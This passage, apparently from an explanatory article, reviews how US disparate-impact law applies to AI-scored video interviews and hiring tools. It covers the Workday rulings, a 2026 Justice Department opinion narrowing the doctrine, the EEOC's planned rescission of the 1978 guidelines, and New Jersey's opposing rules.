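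These rulings allow the claims to go ahead but don't establish that Workday's software discriminates. The agency theory matters for video interviews because, if it holds, a rejected applicant could sue both the employer that used the score and the vendor that produced it, which has the training data and the scores from many employers.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory in their enforcement work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

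On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide federal agencies, then set out the legal argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office claims that nearly every hiring method has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer that fears liability will look at the racial results and change its decisions to suit them, as New Haven did. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the office argues that it therefore also forbids the government to push employers into doing so.

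To keep Title VII constitutional, the office would limit disparate impact to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. At the first step, the applicant would have to prove that the practice itself, not outside factors, caused the gap. At the second, the employer's practice would be presumed job related, and only an irrational or arbitrary practice "with no plausible job-relatedness" could lead to liability. At the third, the alternative practice would have to be just as effective, with cost taken into account. The office also calls the 1978 guidelines unlawful, partly because they list 34 essential items of documentation for a single type of validation study.

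Under this reading, the rejected man in the earlier example would almost certainly lose his case. If the tool scored men lower because they gave shorter answers, the employer could attribute the lower scores to the answers. The employer would not need a validation study, since speaking clearly is plausibly useful in most jobs. A personality score with a correlation of 0.09 might be as easy to defend as one with a correlation of 0.24.

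The opinion would also make reducing gaps riskier. The Office of Legal Counsel treats even a race-neutral measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a vendor that tunes its model to shrink a racial gap, as the 1978 guidelines encouraged, may be breaking the law.

Critics say the office is rewriting the statute. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) argues that the opinion disregards more than fifty years of settled law and Congress's intent in 1991, and would make it easier to exclude capable workers. Former EEOC leaders called it a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

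The text of section 703(k) supports the critics on the employer's defence, because it requires the employer to demonstrate that the practice is job related. In 1989 the Supreme Court left the burden of persuasion on this point with the applicant, but Congress overrode that ruling in 1991. A presumption in the employer's favour would largely undo that change. *Griggs* is also a difficulty for the office, since the company lost without any finding of discriminatory intent. The office replies that the case involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Its constitutional worry has more support. The Supreme Court warned in a 2015 housing case that liability based on statistics alone could push people towards racial quotas, although it upheld disparate-impact claims in that case.

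The opinion doesn't bind the courts. It doesn't change Title VII or affect private and state claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). It also doesn't address age, because the Constitution gives age less protection than race. An applicant over 40 might therefore have a stronger federal disparate-impact claim than a Black applicant, the reverse of the usual position.

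Agencies have begun to act on it. In July 2026 the federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the 1978 guidelines from its own hiring rules. The same month the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which employers break down their workforce by race and sex. It also planned to rescind its interpretation of the guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The plan had reached the White House for review by October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The guidelines remain in place until a final rule takes effect.

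After rescission, employers would still have to defend a practice that has a disparate impact, but they would no longer have the official guidance on how to do so, which courts have long accepted. National Law Review calls it an open question whether judges would continue to apply the same principles, and advises employers to keep their validation records.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted disparate-impact regulations that also cover automated hiring tools. DCI Consulting describes one state's rule under which an applicant can win by naming a less discriminatory alternative, even one that is not equally effective. A company that scores video interviews nationwide could therefore lose a case in that state over a tool that the Justice Department would presume lawful.
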